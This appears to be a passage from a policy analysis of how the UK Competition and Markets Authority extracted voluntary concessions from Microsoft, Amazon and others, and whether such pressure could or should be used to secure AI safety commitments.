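Microsoft and Amazon made their commitments before the CMA had opened a designation case on cloud services. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group had found that each company received up to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud services. It was concerned about the fees customers pay to move their data out of a cloud ("egress fees"), technical obstacles to using several clouds together, and the high prices Microsoft charged rival clouds for its software. The group could have imposed remedies itself, but it recommended that the CMA consider designating both companies.

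The CMA first took customers' and competitors' requests to the two companies. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, sets out what they offered in return:

- Customers can move data out free of charge for 180 days when they switch, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. They qualify even if they move only one service.
- Customers who use several clouds pay no more than cost to transfer data between them.
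- The companies connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- UK customers get the technical standards that the companies adopt under the EU's Data Act.
- Rivals and customers can formally request technical links, and the companies tell the CMA how many requests they receive.

Because the CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software licensing, it announced the investigation into Microsoft's business software described earlier and left cloud services to further talks. As in the invented example, a company under threat gave up fees and kept a more valuable practice.

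EU law had already pushed both companies in this direction, so the CMA was not solely responsible for the changes. In September 2025, Microsoft cut the price of transfers between clouds to cost in both the UK and the EU to comply with the Data Act. The CMA's own contribution was probably the longer switching period and the promise to put the new terms into British contracts. Customers could then sue over those terms, even though the CMA cannot enforce the commitment.

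Others were less sure of the bargain's value. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* noted that Amazon had left further cooperation on technical links to its own discretion. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said that voluntary arrangements outside the designation regime "will not provide real impact". The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* (2026) was more favourable, describing a change "from ball-breaker to deal-maker" that was a good sign for future dealings with the authority.

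The CMA reviewed progress in October 2026. According to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (2026), both companies had dropped their switching fees and begun to connect their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA thought they could do more, particularly to help customers manage logins and access across several clouds. In November, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it began asking developers for evidence on that subject. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation. Microsoft, however, welcomed what it took to be a finding that its position in cloud services does not warrant designation. If it believes it is no longer at risk of designation, it has less reason to make further concessions.

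### Whether the inquiry changed Microsoft's deal with OpenAI

While the CMA was investigating its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on the non-profit's board in July 2024 and loosened its exclusive right to supply computing power in January 2025. Both concessions helped persuade the CMA that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

Regulatory pressure is the more likely explanation for Microsoft giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft lost little by leaving, since it had held the seat for only about seven months and had no vote. It left within weeks of a speech in which Vestager listed the seat among the facts the Commission had examined. Microsoft said it left because the new board had made enough progress.

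The change to exclusivity is harder to attribute to regulatory pressure, because OpenAI also needed more computing power. By 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI had already signed agreements beyond their 2023 contract, and the Stargate project depended on Microsoft's permission to build with other suppliers. The CMA wrote that the companies had changed their arrangements "in light of OpenAI's demand for compute".

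The companies made use of the change in their dealings with the CMA. The CMA's account of the new terms cites answers that both companies gave in October 2024, three months before the public announcement. On 13 January 2025, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft told the CMA that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier "in practice".

The terms are mixed evidence of regulatory pressure. Microsoft kept exclusivity over the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models, although one of the CMA's main concerns was that rival clouds would be unable to offer those models. A company trying to remove every competition concern would have given that up as well. But the legal question was how far OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and OpenAI's new freedom to buy computing capacity elsewhere was enough to settle it.

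Later events support the commercial explanation. In April 2026, more than a year after the CMA closed its inquiry, Microsoft gave up much more of its exclusivity when OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon. OpenAI's need for computing therefore probably caused the January 2025 change, though the inquiry may have affected its timing and wording. To claim credit for a concession, an authority needs evidence that the company would not have made it otherwise, and the CMA's published decision contains none.

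All these concessions concerned markets: streaming rights, app rankings, exit fees, a board seat and a supply contract. Meta's changes to Muse's terms came closest to addressing product safety, but they were about fairness to customers. No company offered outside testing, incident reports to a public body, better security for model weights or a promise to halt.

### Passing documents to safety bodies

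An investigation might still help safety officials if the CMA could show them what it found. In a merger case, for example, it might come across an email in which a developer's managers agree to skip a test for dangerous abilities.

The CMA may use the email for its own work, for example in a consumer case if the developer had advertised that it ran the test. It may also quote the email in a published decision if necessary, though companies usually ask the CMA to delete such material.

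Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 restricts what else it may do. An official who discloses information about a business that the CMA obtained through its functions commits a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, unless an exception applies. The main exceptions allow the CMA to:

- disclose the information with the company's consent
- pass it to a body that needs it for functions under one of the statutes listed in the Act, such as the communications regulator Ofcom
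- pass it to investigators or prosecutors for use in a criminal case.

Even then, the CMA must consider whether disclosure would harm the company's legitimate interests and how much of the information the recipient needs. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 separately lets public authorities give ministers information for a review under that Act, so the email could reach ministers if someone were buying the developer.

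The AI Security Institute fits none of these exceptions easily. The CMA cannot pass it documents to help it perform statutory functions, because it has none. The CMA could show the Institute the email to get technical advice on the CMA's own case, but the Institute could not use the email to decide which models to test. Ministers can add statutes to the list, but Parliament would first have to give the Institute a role in law.

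The CMA could also ask the developer for consent. A developer already cooperating with the Institute might agree, but would be least likely to do so when the document was damaging.

### What weakens the threat

The government has made it less likely that the CMA will carry out its threats. The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), issued in May, calls economic growth the "overriding national priority" of ministers and asks the CMA to make Britain more attractive to international investors. Ministers told the CMA to favour interventions that promote growth, avoid duplicating the work of foreign authorities, and look for collaborative ways to resolve problems. They also asked it to support the government's plan for adopting AI. The steer does not mention AI safety. It says the CMA must exercise its functions independently, and it applies only where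 the CMA has discretion, but that includes deciding which investigations to open.

Four months earlier, ministers had replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink. *CMA's problems 'greater than one man'*, in The Global Legal Post, reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had asked him to step down, and described the technology industry's earlier anger at the first Activision decision. Government sources told the BBC that they wanted to show they were serious about growth while ministers were at Davos seeking investment (*Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*). Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests", Retail Week reported.

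Doug Gurr, the former Amazon executive who replaced Bokkerink, is now the CMA's permanent chair. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope* records reservations about the appointment and concerns about the CMA's approach to enforcement. When the CMA announced its March 2026 decision on cloud services and business software, it disclosed that Gurr had taken no part. His absence answers the most obvious objection to the decision, though companies can still remember why Bokkerink left.

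The CMA also has few staff to carry out a threat. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) puts the staff of the CMA's digital markets unit at around 60, compared with a planned 200.

Companies can also put pressure on regulators. In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features from the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Microsoft announced $30 billion of spending in the UK in September 2025, and officials can take that into account without Microsoft raising it. President Trump added to the pressure in August 2025 by threatening tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

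Suppose the cloud company in the invented example now puts the chance of designation at 10% instead of 40% and expects the investigation to last four months. Its expected cost of scrutiny is £12 million plus £20 million, or £32 million. Dropping its exit fees, at a cost of £30 million, is barely worthwhile, and the CMA would not get any concession that cost the company much more.

### The case against using pressure for safety

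The developer in the invented example saves £1.2 billion by accepting outside testing only if the CMA then drops the case. If the testing does not address a competition problem, the CMA cannot lawfully drop the case in exchange for it, because a public body may not use its powers for a purpose other than the one they were given for. The rule covers pressure as well as formal orders. In 1988 the High Court ruled against Lewisham's council, which had boycotted Shell's products partly to make the Shell group cut its ties with South Africa. A developer with good lawyers would therefore expect a promise to accept testing to make no difference to the case, and would not offer one.

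If the CMA accepted such promises, companies would offer them in place of more expensive remedies. The cloud company might propose a £20 million safety audit to avoid losing a licensing practice worth £400 million. Its software customers would keep paying the higher prices, and the CMA would have given up a remedy it understands without being able to judge the replacement.

Informal deals also make the law less predictable. Macfarlanes points out that the CMA's guidance does not provide for negotiations before a designation investigation. Third parties have no formal standing in such talks, and no statute governs how the CMA monitors or enforces what the companies promise. If a deal included a safety commitment, smaller developers would be among those left out, and customers might later expect them to meet a standard that Microsoft or Google had negotiated without them.

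Companies would also have less reason to trust the CMA. They hand over candid documents partly because the law limits what the CMA can do with them. If they expected it to use merger files to press them on safety, their staff would write less down and their lawyers would contest more of its demands for documents, which would make the CMA worse at its main job.

The CMA has made a similar distinction. When some MPs wanted it to make Britain less dependent on foreign cloud companies in March 2026, it replied that technological sovereignty, resilience and security policy involve trade-offs that are "clearly for government to make". The same reasoning applies to how much risk the public should accept from a frontier model.

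### The case for it

The main argument for using pressure is that Britain has no frontier AI statute and ministers have set no date for one. Talks can also be much quicker than formal rules. Google's publisher requirement took nearly two years, while Meta changed Muse's terms within weeks. A small safety improvement this year might be worth more than a better one that comes after two more generations of models.

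Voluntary promises can also become legally binding through contracts. Amazon and Microsoft put their cloud commitments into their customers' contracts, and a developer could do the same with a promise to report security failures.

Some kinds of pressure are lawful even on a strict view of the CMA's purpose. The CMA can ask about safety where it affects customers' choice of model, and it can publish what it expects of companies that sell AI agents to the public. Ministers can negotiate over testing at the same time, as they did with the developers in the autumn of 2026, provided they and the CMA do not trade concessions in one process for concessions in the other. A company dealing with both may well decide to be more accommodating, even if nobody has asked it to link the two.

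Informal pressure suits promises that are easy to keep and whose results customers or officials can soon check, such as publishing a safety policy or accepting an audit. It is much less suited to commitments that have to last. Apple and Google have a reason to keep reporting to the CMA because their designations run until October 2030. If a developer promised to test every new model in order to improve its relations with the regulator during a merger review, it would lose that reason to keep testing when the review closed.
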